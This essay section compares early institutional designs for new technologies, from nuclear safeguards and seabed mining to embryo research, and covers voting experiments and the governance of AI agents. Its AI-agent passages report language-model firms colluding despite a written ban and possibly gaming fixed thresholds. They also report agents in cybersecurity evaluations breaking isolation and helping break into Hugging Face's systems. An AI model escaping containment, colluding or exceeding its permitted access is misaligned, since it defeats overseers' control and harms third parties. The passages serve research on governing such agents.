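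The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each government would punish its own violators. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat the plan.

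Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems might have doomed the plan. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Many American officials didn't want to give up a weapon they expected to monopolise for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

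Inspection also posed a problem that goodwill might not have solved. For the United States to be sure that the Soviet Union had no secret programme, its inspectors would have had to see enough to identify targets for American bombers. An agreement is possible only if each side can tolerate the least inspection that would satisfy the other. The consultants' design can be read as an attempt to reduce the inspection each side needed, and it is hard to see how anyone could have reduced it further. The design failed because the consultants wrongly assumed that both governments feared an arms race more than they feared each other.

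### Nuclear safeguards after the failure

Governments eventually built a system closer to the one the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants owned by countries and companies. Its first inspection system, adopted in 1961, covered only small reactors, and members extended it to larger reactors and other plants over the following years.

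One provision of the agency's founding statute let a country request inspections of its own nuclear activities. David Fischer, a former agency official, conveys how odd this looked when he asks in *Safeguards*, "What nation in its right mind would inflict safeguards upon itself?" Yet the agency now uses this provision to inspect the many countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The statute's drafters had created a general power, and others later found the main use for it.

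Under the treaty, countries declared their nuclear material and inspectors checked the declarations. In practice this assumed that the declarations were complete. After the Gulf War of 1991 the Security Council ordered inspections in Iraq, which had joined the treaty. According to Mayhew (2023), the inspectors found that Iraq had failed to declare significant activities that were part of a weapons programme. Some of the work had gone on at a site that inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

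Barnard and colleagues had warned that "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" built on a principle one has never heard of. Iraq's case was more embarrassing because one of its enrichment methods was an electromagnetic process that the United States had used in 1945 and later published. The inspectors could have recognised this process if they had visited the building where Iraq used it.

The agency's members responded by deciding that existing agreements already entitled the agency to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct, which gave inspectors more authority without a new treaty. Other measures required further consent, so in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which a country reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. The agency had approved 46 of these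 protocols by December 1999. By September 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 132 of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons had ratified one.

Governments took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on the new rules, and decades to apply them widely. Countries can still refuse. Iran applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in 2021. The consultants were right that inspectors would miss things if they saw only what governments chose to show them, but seem to have been too pessimistic about how much inspection governments would accept. Most countries have never built a bomb, although alliances and the cost of a weapons programme are part of the reason.

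### The deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of ore lie scattered over large parts of the deep ocean floor. By the 1960s people knew they contained nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and some engineers expected companies to start collecting them soon. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that the richest countries would divide the seabed among themselves. He proposed treating it as the "common heritage of mankind", and in 1970 the General Assembly endorsed the idea with no votes against.

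This principle rules out owning the seabed and requires people to share the benefits, but it doesn't determine who should do the mining. Negotiators spent nine years on the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982, and in Part XI they specified a complete institution:

- An International Seabed Authority would control all mining beyond national waters.
- The Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and member states would finance its first mine.
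- A company that wanted a site would have to find an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would choose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries.
- Companies would have to sell their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if it couldn't buy the technology elsewhere.
- A ceiling on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

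The ceiling limited the combined nickel output of seabed mines to the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of any growth after that. If demand started at a million tonnes a year and grew by 3 percent annually, the ceiling in the fifth year of mining would be about 270,000 tonnes, with 159,000 from the earlier growth and 111,000 from the later growth. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes of this for the Enterprise.

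The formula has never been needed, because metal prices fell in the 1980s, mines on land supplied enough nickel, and the new industry didn't develop. The United States refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial countries stayed out as well. They objected to financing a competitor, to selling it their technology, and to the treaty's revision clause. Under that clause, a conference would review the system fifteen years after mining began, and if it couldn't agree on changes within five years, three quarters of the members could impose amendments on the rest. A country that expected to be outvoted had reason to see this as a risk. Revision clauses can therefore make an early agreement harder to reach, depending on who can make the revisions.

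The Secretary-General began informal talks about these objections in 1990, according to the United Nations. They led to the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, which the General Assembly adopted by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Its preamble reaffirms the common heritage of mankind and mentions "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches". The rest of the text removes much of the 1982 design, often by listing articles that "shall not apply".

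| Feature | 1982 design | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | States must finance its first mine | States have no duty to finance it, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies may have to sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise and developing countries seek it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling based on nickel demand | No ceiling; ordinary trade rules limit subsidies |
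| Revision | A conference could impose amendments | The Assembly may review the system at any time if the Council recommends it |

The agreement also changed who could stop a decision. The Authority's Council has 36 members and four chambers: four large consumers of the metals, four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, four major exporters, and the developing countries elected to other seats. A majority in any chamber can block an important decision, so three investor countries can block one that the other 33 members support. When experts recommend approving a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days.

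*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a general trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it demands of them. The seabed negotiators had demanded a lot, and too few of the countries with the money and the ships joined. In 1994 they gave up most of their demands in return for wider membership. The 1994 text offers a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States, but the United States still hasn't joined.

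The principle, the Authority and the procedure for dividing sites survived. Under this procedure, a company divides a site in two and the Authority chooses one of the halves. This gives the company a reason to make both halves good, and it works whatever the price of nickel. The 1994 negotiators also adopted an "evolutionary approach", under which the Authority would set up its various bodies only as the work required them. They could make such changes because no mines existed yet, so no mining company had built its business around the old rules.

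They had a harder time anticipating later disputes. In the 1970s people argued mainly about how to share the money. Biologists have since found that the deep sea contains far more life than most people had assumed, and about forty governments now want a pause or a ban on mining it.

The 1994 agreement also gives the Council two years to finish the Authority's mining regulations once a country requests them because one of its companies wants to apply to mine. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider the application anyway. Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, triggered this clause in 2021. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023 and was still negotiating the regulations two years later.

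In April 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 law, which Congress had passed during the treaty negotiations. Within days, The Metals Company applied for a permit to mine in international waters in the Pacific. In January 2026 the responsible agency changed its rules so that companies could apply to explore and mine in a single process. The American government regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas that a treaty it never joined can't remove. The Authority's secretary-general and many member states, including China, reply that nobody may mine the common heritage with only one country's permit. The 1994 revision brought in most industrial countries, but it couldn't bind the United States, which had been the main reason for the revision.

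### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists in California showed that they could insert genes from another organism into bacteria, which would then copy them, a technique called recombinant DNA. They used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Another researcher, Paul Berg, had been planning to join DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters to DNA that could carry it into *E. coli*. Nobody knew whether such bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

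About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to start again. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, leaving a question that biologists felt competent to answer. The participants agreed that the precautions for an experiment should match its estimated risk, and that some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. They also adopted the biologist Sydney Brenner's idea that, besides working behind sealed doors, researchers could use bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

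The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and three levels of biological containment. Experiments with DNA from riskier sources required stricter combinations of the two. DNA from monkeys needed more containment than DNA from frogs, on the theory that DNA from a close relative of humans was more likely to contain something harmful to people.

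Some of the rules set numerical limits. At the middle level of biological containment, no more than one in a hundred million bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so about ten thousand might survive a spill with the DNA intact. Whether that was safe depended on what the DNA did, which nobody could say in 1976. The guidelines also generally banned experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the recombinant DNA was known to make harmful products.

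The evidence came quickly. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lost so many of the abilities it would need to cause an epidemic that adding a few genes wouldn't restore them. That same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions, which bacteria can't remove, so most of these genes wouldn't work in bacteria. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the risk directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, under the strictest containment. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

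The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few years, and by the early 1980s most common experiments needed no special approval. The assumption that ordinary combinations of genes might well be dangerous had proved wrong, but laboratories still match containment to risk, using four levels.

This is probably the best example of a design that included a way to correct it. The guidelines were conditions for receiving a grant, so the NIH could change them without asking Congress. The restrictions also made Rowe and Martin's experiment safe enough to do. But the historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that evidence doesn't fully explain the change. Universities and companies wanted to exploit the technique and feared falling behind foreign competitors, and the scientists who judged the risks mostly wanted to get on with their work. She also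 thinks accounts of the Falmouth meeting made the participants sound more united and reassuring than they were.

These causes are hard to separate because the evidence and the interests both favoured relaxing the rules. We don't know what would have happened if Rowe and Martin's mice had fallen ill. The NIH would have had to tighten its rules against the wishes of a growing industry, and the guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money. More than a dozen bills in Congress would have extended controls to everyone, but none passed. A body that licenses AI might find it as easy as the NIH did to loosen its requirements if models turn out to be harmless, but much harder to tighten them if they turn out to be harmful.

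### Human embryos

Louise Brown, the first child conceived outside the human body, was born in England in 1978. Her birth showed that scientists could keep human embryos alive in a dish for a few days and study them. Almost no British law covered this. In 1982 the government asked a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policies on fertility treatment and embryo research.

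Some people told the committee that an embryo has the same rights as a child. Others thought it was a cluster of cells that scientists could use in any worthwhile research. Warnock didn't think philosophy could settle this disagreement by discovering when a person begins to exist. In its 1984 report, the committee argued that this question only looks like a question of fact, and that people's answers already contain moral judgments. It went directly to how people ought to treat embryos.

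The Warnock committee answered that an embryo deserves some protection in law, though less than a child, and that research should be legal only under licence and only up to a fixed age. Warnock didn't derive this from a general moral theory. She thought counting benefits and harms left out most people's important feeling that some things should simply not happen. The report says that "there must be some barriers that are not to be crossed". People disagreed about where the barrier should be, but she thought nearly everyone wanted one. This was what Cass Sunstein later called an incompletely theorised agreement, though an imperfect one, because three members opposed all research on embryos and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

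The committee chose fourteen days. At about that age, a groove called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body's axis will be. An embryo can split into twins only until roughly the same point, so some people regard that point as the beginning of an individual. These are reasons to choose a day near the fourteenth, but they don't rule out other days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested seventeen days, when the nervous system begins to form, and other groups wanted the limit to be when implantation in the womb would normally be complete.

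Warnock thought it was more important for the limit to be definite than to be the only correct one. If the law had allowed research "for a reasonable time", scientists and their critics would have argued about every experiment, and the public couldn't have been sure that the time wouldn't keep growing. A limit of fourteen days is easy for anyone to check. A voting age works in a similar way. People's judgment doesn't suddenly change when they turn eighteen, but testing each voter's maturity would cause much worse arguments than using a fixed age.

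Parliament took six years to act and nearly chose the opposite policy, a ban on embryo research. A 1985 bill to impose the ban won a large majority in an early vote and failed only because its opponents used up the time for debate. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics and applied the fourteen-day limit. By the time Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, it could see how such a body worked.

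The act created a permanent Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. It also made keeping an embryo in the laboratory a crime after the primitive streak appears or after fourteen days, whichever comes first, not counting any time the embryo is frozen. To keep the Authority independent of the people it licenses, the act bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing it, but requires some of the other members to have that expertise. The design therefore covered all five levels of specification, from an aim down to a number.

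The first part of the act to fail was its definition of an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which had seemed safe in 1990. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg, without fertilisation. In 2001 a judge ruled that the act didn't cover human embryos made this way, and Parliament rushed through a law against cloning babies. Higher courts later overturned the ruling, reasoning that Parliament had meant to cover all living human embryos but hadn't imagined this kind.

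Other changes went more smoothly because the act had provided for them. It listed the purposes for which the Authority could license research, mostly concerning infertility and inherited disease, and let ministers add to the list with Parliament's approval. Ministers did so in 2001 to allow research on stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. In 2008 Parliament revised the act more thoroughly and broadened its definition of an embryo, but kept the fourteen-day limit.

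The limit lasted partly because for a long time scientists had no way to reach it. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, kept embryos developing for twelve or thirteen days and ended the experiments because of the limit. Researchers now say it prevents them from studying the period when many miscarriages and birth defects begin.

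In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its general ban on growing human embryos past fourteen days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023. Britain's Authority proposed the same limit in November 2024, but Parliament would have to change the act. A common argument for 28 days is that scientists can study later stages using tissue that women donate after ending a pregnancy, so they need embryos in a dish only until then.

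Someone who trusted the original limit as a barrier might feel cheated if Parliament moves it as soon as scientists can reach it. Supporters of a change can reply that the committee chose fourteen days based on what was known in 1984, and that a democracy may reconsider. Both views seem right. A limit that reassures people by staying fixed loses some of their trust each time a legislature changes it. Scientists have also begun to build structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, that look much like early embryos. It isn't clear that fourteen days means anything for a structure that was never fertilised and may not develop in the usual order.

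### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Principle | Most detailed level reached | Assumption that failed | What happened to the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Remove dangerous work from national control | Rules, with key decisions left open | Rival governments would give up the bomb | Governments rejected it, then built an inspection system and tightened it after 1991 |
| Deep seabed, 1982 | The seabed is the common heritage of mankind | Parameters | Mining would begin soon, and rich countries would accept the terms | Negotiators removed most of the economic rules in 1994 and kept the Authority |
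| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Match containment to estimated risk | Parameters | Common experiments might well be dangerous | The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years |
| Human embryos, 1990 | Embryos deserve some protection, with a definite limit | Parameters | Every embryo comes from fertilisation | Parliament widened the definition and kept the limit |

In each case people kept something like the original aim and changed much of the design meant to serve it. Numbers were not always the first thing to change, since the fourteen-day limit has outlasted the definition of an embryo in the same act. The ceiling on nickel was based on a market forecast, and the NIH's survival rate was a guess about danger, so new facts could show that either was wrong. The fourteen-day limit marks a place to stop, so it had to be clear and roughly acceptable. A computing threshold for AI models is mostly a guess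 about danger. A legislature could also use one as a place to stop, but it would then have to defend the threshold as an agreed line and not claim that models below it are safe.

These comparisons are only suggestive. Three of the four designs became law or official rules. Even if the four were a random sample of institutions designed early, that result would be compatible with a true adoption rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. But they were not chosen at random, and they are famous because the technologies were important, the records are good and the stories seem to have a moral. Proposals that no government took seriously and rules for inventions that came to nothing left fewer traces.

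Researchers also return to the same few stories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, lists several studies of the years around the first atomic bomb. Even ten papers about the Baruch Plan would cover only one event. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their own study has this limitation and add that one large shock could have changed the outcome. One historian they cite speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in 1945. They therefore recommend studying how people made decisions along the way and putting less weight on the outcome.

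Hindsight also affects which assumption seems to have failed. The seabed treaty looks premature because metal prices fell. If nickel had become scarce in 1985, historians might now praise the negotiators for having a mining code ready, or blame them for a production ceiling that made the shortage worse. And no case shows what would have happened without the early design. Recombinant DNA research might have been just as safe without the Asilomar conference, and British embryo research might have stopped altogether if Warnock's committee hadn't given Parliament a limit to vote for. Finding out what an institution does requires comparing places that have it with otherwise similar places that don't.

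## Experiments and statistical studies of institutions

Economists can make such comparisons in a laboratory by randomly choosing which groups get a rule. The institutions they test are tiny, often a single fine in a group of a few students. But these experiments can separate factors that occur together in historical cases, such as the content of a rule and who chose it.

### Rules people choose and rules others impose

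People often seem more likely to obey a rule when they have had a say in it. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites research finding that farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had written the rules themselves, and that tax evasion was lower in Swiss cantons with more democratic participation. These findings don't prove that participation was the cause, because communities that write their own rules may have been more cooperative to begin with.

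Their experiment removes this doubt. In 2006, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, each round against a randomly chosen member of their group. Each player could earn more by defecting, whatever the other player did, but both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. The table shows a player's points, and 50 points were worth a dollar.

| Player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
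|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect | 60, or 48 with a fine | 40 |

Over the first ten rounds, cooperation fell from 32 percent to 7 percent. Each group then voted on whether to introduce a fine of 12 points for anyone who defected against a cooperator. The computer chose at random whether to count the votes and, if not, whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their votes or the computer had decided this, and then played ten more rounds.

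The fine makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If a player thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from cooperating and 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better only if *p* is above 30/32, or about 94 percent. Knowing that the group chose the fine might make her more confident that her partner will cooperate.

These are the shares of students who cooperated in the first round after the fine came in:

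| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting, because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, who were more cooperative anyway. Among supporters alone, where this bias doesn't arise, the fine raised cooperation by 58 percentage points when the group had chosen it and by 34 when the computer had. After adjusting for the mix of voters, Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that the fine's effect was about 40 percent larger when the group had chosen it.

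The comparison between supporters involves only 55 students in one group and 33 in the other. The gap between the groups stayed at 20 to 32 points through the remaining rounds, though in three of the ten rounds it was not statistically significant even at the 10 percent level.

If the result holds more widely, a designer can't work out a rule's effect from its content alone. A government that tests a reporting rule by imposing it on randomly chosen companies learns how companies respond to an imposed rule, but they might respond differently to one they had agreed to. People who inherit an institution didn't choose it, like the students whose votes the computer ignored. A licensing body that voters approved in 2027 might therefore lose some of their cooperation by 2037 even if its rules stayed the same, although a half-hour experiment can't show this.

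Letting people choose their own rules can also reduce cooperation if they choose badly. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, had people play a game in which each group member decides how much to pay into a common pot, then sorted them into cooperative and uncooperative groups based on how they had played. Each group played again under an institution with rules about contributions, monitoring, rewards and punishments. Both kinds of group generally contributed a lot when the rules were fixed and the punishments were high, but the uncooperative groups failed to reach high levels of cooperation when they could vote on the rules.

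The two experiments are compatible. A vote can strengthen a rule among people who support it, but a group that most needs a rule may be unable to adopt one. A legislature can impose licences on AI companies that would never agree on them. No higher authority can impose rules on rival governments, so a treaty between them is closer to the experimental condition in which uncooperative groups wrote their own rules.

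### Voters who misjudge a rule

Nearly half of the students at Brown voted against the fine, though it could have helped them escape the dilemma. *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) suggests that voters notice how a new policy would hurt them if everyone behaved as before, but underestimate how much it would change other people's behaviour.

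Suppose two players each get 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the other gets 2. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 4. Now suppose cooperating is taxed by 1 and defecting by 5. The tax lowers both players' earnings for any given pair of choices, but each player now earns more by cooperating, getting 9 instead of 7 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of −1 if the other defects. Both therefore cooperate and get 9. A player who expects both to keep defecting votes against the tax because she expects it to reduce her earnings from 4 to −1, when it would actually raise them to 9.

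In their experiment with games of this kind, most participants voted against taxes that would have solved the dilemma. Participants also supported changes that offered a direct benefit but created a dilemma where there had been none. The researchers found that mistaken beliefs about how others would respond helped cause these votes.

How well voters understand a situation seems to affect which institutions they choose. In the earlier experiment at Brown, students with higher mathematics scores were more likely to vote for the fine, and Pedro Dal Bó's survey of the field reports another experiment suggesting that people's votes for efficient institutions may depend on how well they understand the situation. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants the public to choose an institution for a new technology. Voters can easily imagine a licence delaying a product they want, but they would also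 have to predict how companies would change their safety testing in response, without any experience to draw on.

A designer might adapt a policy to the mistakes people make when judging it. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, asked participants to choose between an inefficient status quo and one of several reforms that would have made them better off. Only 27.5 percent supported a reform that worked like a pollution tax. Support rose to 41.7 percent when they added what they call priority incentives, and to 70 percent for a reform that used only those incentives.

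These incentives matter mainly in situations that won't arise if the reform works. They attract voters who wrongly expect others to carry on as before, and who therefore think those situations will arise. Most of the increase in support came from these voters. Ghidoni and colleagues present the work as preliminary, but it suggests that two rules with the same aim, and much the same result once people adjust to them, can have very different chances of adoption. A theory that specifies only how an institution should work would not explain this difference.

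### A rule found by machine learning

In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to find a rule that would win a vote, rather than asking people to vote on a rule that theorists had written. They called this approach "Democratic AI".

Players in groups of four received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a redistribution rule determined how much each player got back. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and contribute both. If the fund grows by 60 percent, it rises from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers compared the system's redistribution rule with three standard ones.

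| Rule | Basis for sharing | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Koster and colleagues used records of human play to build simulated players, and the system tested rules on them until it found one that would attract many votes. New human players then tried the learned rule and a standard rule and voted between them, and a majority preferred the learned rule. It was close to the liberal egalitarian rule, but it gave almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half of what they had.

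Koster and colleagues set the aim of winning a majority vote and used the search to find the rule and its numbers. Their players also voted after playing under both rules, which gave them evidence that voters on an untried policy lack. But the aim needs as much justification as any other principle. When one player is rich and three are poor, a rule can win three votes to one by treating the rich player badly. The researchers acknowledged the danger of a tyranny of the majority, and more training can't remove it if the system is already optimizing for the aim its designers gave it.

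In a 2025 sequel by many of the same researchers, players received resources from a shared pool that would last only if enough of them gave something back. The learned policy was more generous when the pool was full, and it temporarily cut off players who kept everything. It produced a larger and more equal surplus than the standard policies. The researchers then studied the learned policy and wrote a simpler one that they could explain, which players preferred to the original. This is encouraging for anyone who agrees with Rost that citizens must be able to assess the reasons behind the power over them, because a designer could use machine learning to discover a rule and still give people one they can understand.

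### AI agents as subjects

Koster's team used simulated players only to help with the search. Other researchers want to experiment on populations of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision).

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training each agent to behave well isn't enough, because agents that seem harmless individually may do harm together. They propose governing agents from outside with a "governance graph", a public chart of the statuses an agent can have (such as "under review" or "penalised"), the evidence that changes its status, and the consequences that follow.

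Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested the idea in a simulated market. Two companies, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much to make of each of two products, and prices fell as they made more. Companies in this position can raise their profits by dividing the market so that each dominates one product, and earlier research had found that language models learn to do this without being told.

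Some pairs of companies had no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their instructions. A third set operated under the institution, in which one program looked for signs of collusion and another issued warnings, fines and suspensions. The fines started at 35 percent of a round's profit and rose to 100 percent. The researchers used three models in six pairings and ran each pairing 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition.

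| Result | No rules | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When GPT-5 Mini ran both companies, the average score was higher with the ban (3.6) than without it (2.9). Without enforcement, the ban was what Madison called a "parchment barrier." The institution, by contrast, lowered the average score in all six pairings. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance only about 3 percent of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). This test is more cautious than treating the 90 runs as independent, since runs with the same models have much in common.

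The researchers took the outline of their design from theory but set many of its parameters through trials, which is the most relevant part of the study for a designer. They based the thresholds for detecting collusion on economic theory and refined them in trial runs. For the fines and other settings, they tried a small set of candidate institutions, discarded those that failed to reduce severe collusion, and tested the best ones on a second family of models. They then varied the main features separately before fixing the design and collecting the results above.

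One of these parameters is a limit on market concentration, which determines when a company has recovered enough to earn relief from its penalties. The standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, which is 0.5 when two companies split a product equally and 1 when one company makes it all. The limit is 0.65, which allows one of two companies to have about 77 percent of a product. Economic theory explains why more concentration is worse, but it gives no reason to set the limit at 77 percent.

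The experiment probably overstates how well the institution works. The researchers tuned the institution's settings but kept the text of the ban fixed. The institution also punished the same kinds of concentration that they used to score collusion, so companies could improve their scores by avoiding what triggered fines. Total profits fell by 16 percent, but the fines account for part of that, and it is hard to say how much customers would have gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. This seems more likely with stronger models than with the small, cheap 2025 models they used.

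The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. A program can impose fines instantly, but a human regulator that fined companies so often would spend years in court.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes a broader research programme in which populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources work under different rules. One of his reasons is an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Nobody had designed an institution for these agents, so they improvised one, dividing up tasks and developing shared conventions. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

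Törnberg derives seven principles from research on human institutions and treats them as hypotheses. He illustrates them with scientific publishing, where agents can already write and review papers.

| Principle | Possible rule for a journal run by AI agents | What an experiment could test |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Whether reviews improve or become superficial |
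| Accountable authority | Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and authors can appeal | Whether a few established editors gain too much power |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge soundness, and a separate process judges importance | Whether judgments become more reliable without a loss of coordination |
| Independent judgment | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing anyone else's | When sharing information helps agents find errors |
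| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for replications and well-founded challenges | Whether constant scrutiny corrects errors or adds noise |
| Human direction | People set the research goals, and agents choose the methods | Whether fixed goals prevent unexpected discoveries |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare rules by experiment and revise them | How written rules interact with habits the agents develop |

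The principles are mostly criteria, in the sense used for the licensing body, and the middle column lists procedures and rules that might satisfy them. Törnberg runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, that uses five of the principles, but he has not yet reported results. He also points out that an experiment can show whether agents keep to the goals people give them, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

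### From agents to people

Törnberg warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for AI agents. Applying results from AI agents to human institutions is at least as doubtful. The agents in the simulated market were trying to maximise profit and had no careers, friends or reputations outside the game. At Brown, students responded to the same fine differently depending on who had chosen it. If agents in a repeat of that experiment cooperated more after a vote, it would be hard to tell whether they trusted one another more or were imitating the people in published experiments, which are probably in their training data.

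Agents can imitate people quite well in some tasks. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. The agents predicted these people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the survey asked about attitudes people already had, while a designer needs to know how people would act under an institution that doesn't exist yet.

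The inference is safer in some cases than in others. If the institution will govern AI agents, then agents are the right subjects, though results from this year's models may not apply to next year's. Companies that pursue profit under clear rules probably resemble the simulated firms more than voters do. A designer may also learn more from a rule's failure than from its success. If agents avoid a fine by staying just below a threshold, a company's lawyers could probably find the same loophole. But a rule that no agent evaded might still fail because people resented it. So a designer could use agents to discard bad rules cheaply and then test the remaining ones on people, as Koster and colleagues did.

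### Why some constitutions last

Institutions that govern whole countries are too large for experiments, so researchers look for patterns across many cases. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 constitutions adopted since 1789. About half lasted less than nineteen years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution expire after nineteen years, so that no generation would have to live under another's laws.

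Wars, coups and other crises explain much of the variation in how long constitutions last, but Elkins and colleagues found that design was also linked to lifespan. Constitutions lasted longer if more groups had helped make and approve them, if they were easier to amend, and if they were more detailed.

The last result is surprising because a detailed text has more provisions that can go out of date. Elkins and colleagues explain it by treating a constitution as a bargain between groups who will later be tempted to abandon it. They argue that negotiating the details forces the groups to reveal what they want and gives more of them something to protect. India's 1950 constitution is among the longest in the world, and its parliament has amended it more than a hundred times. The American constitution has lasted since 1789 despite being short and very hard to amend, so it is a poor guide to what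 usually happens.

This suggests that designers can write detailed rules and still leave room for change. For example, a statute could specify a licensing body's rules closely and also make them easy to revise. But the parties have to accept both the rules and the way they can be revised. The seabed treaty's detailed rules and its revision clause both drove countries away.

The findings are correlations, however. A country with calm politics may find it easier both to include everyone in the drafting and to keep the resulting constitution. A bad constitution can also last a long time if the people it favours are strong enough to defend it. And constitutional detail mostly concerns offices, rights and procedures, which people have argued about for centuries, so the study doesn't imply that a statute would last longer if its drafters included more numbers they had to guess.

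### Regulation that plans to change

A legislature that makes its rules easy to revise still has to learn when to revise them. Adaptive regulation is meant to provide for both from the start, by collecting evidence and scheduling reviews.

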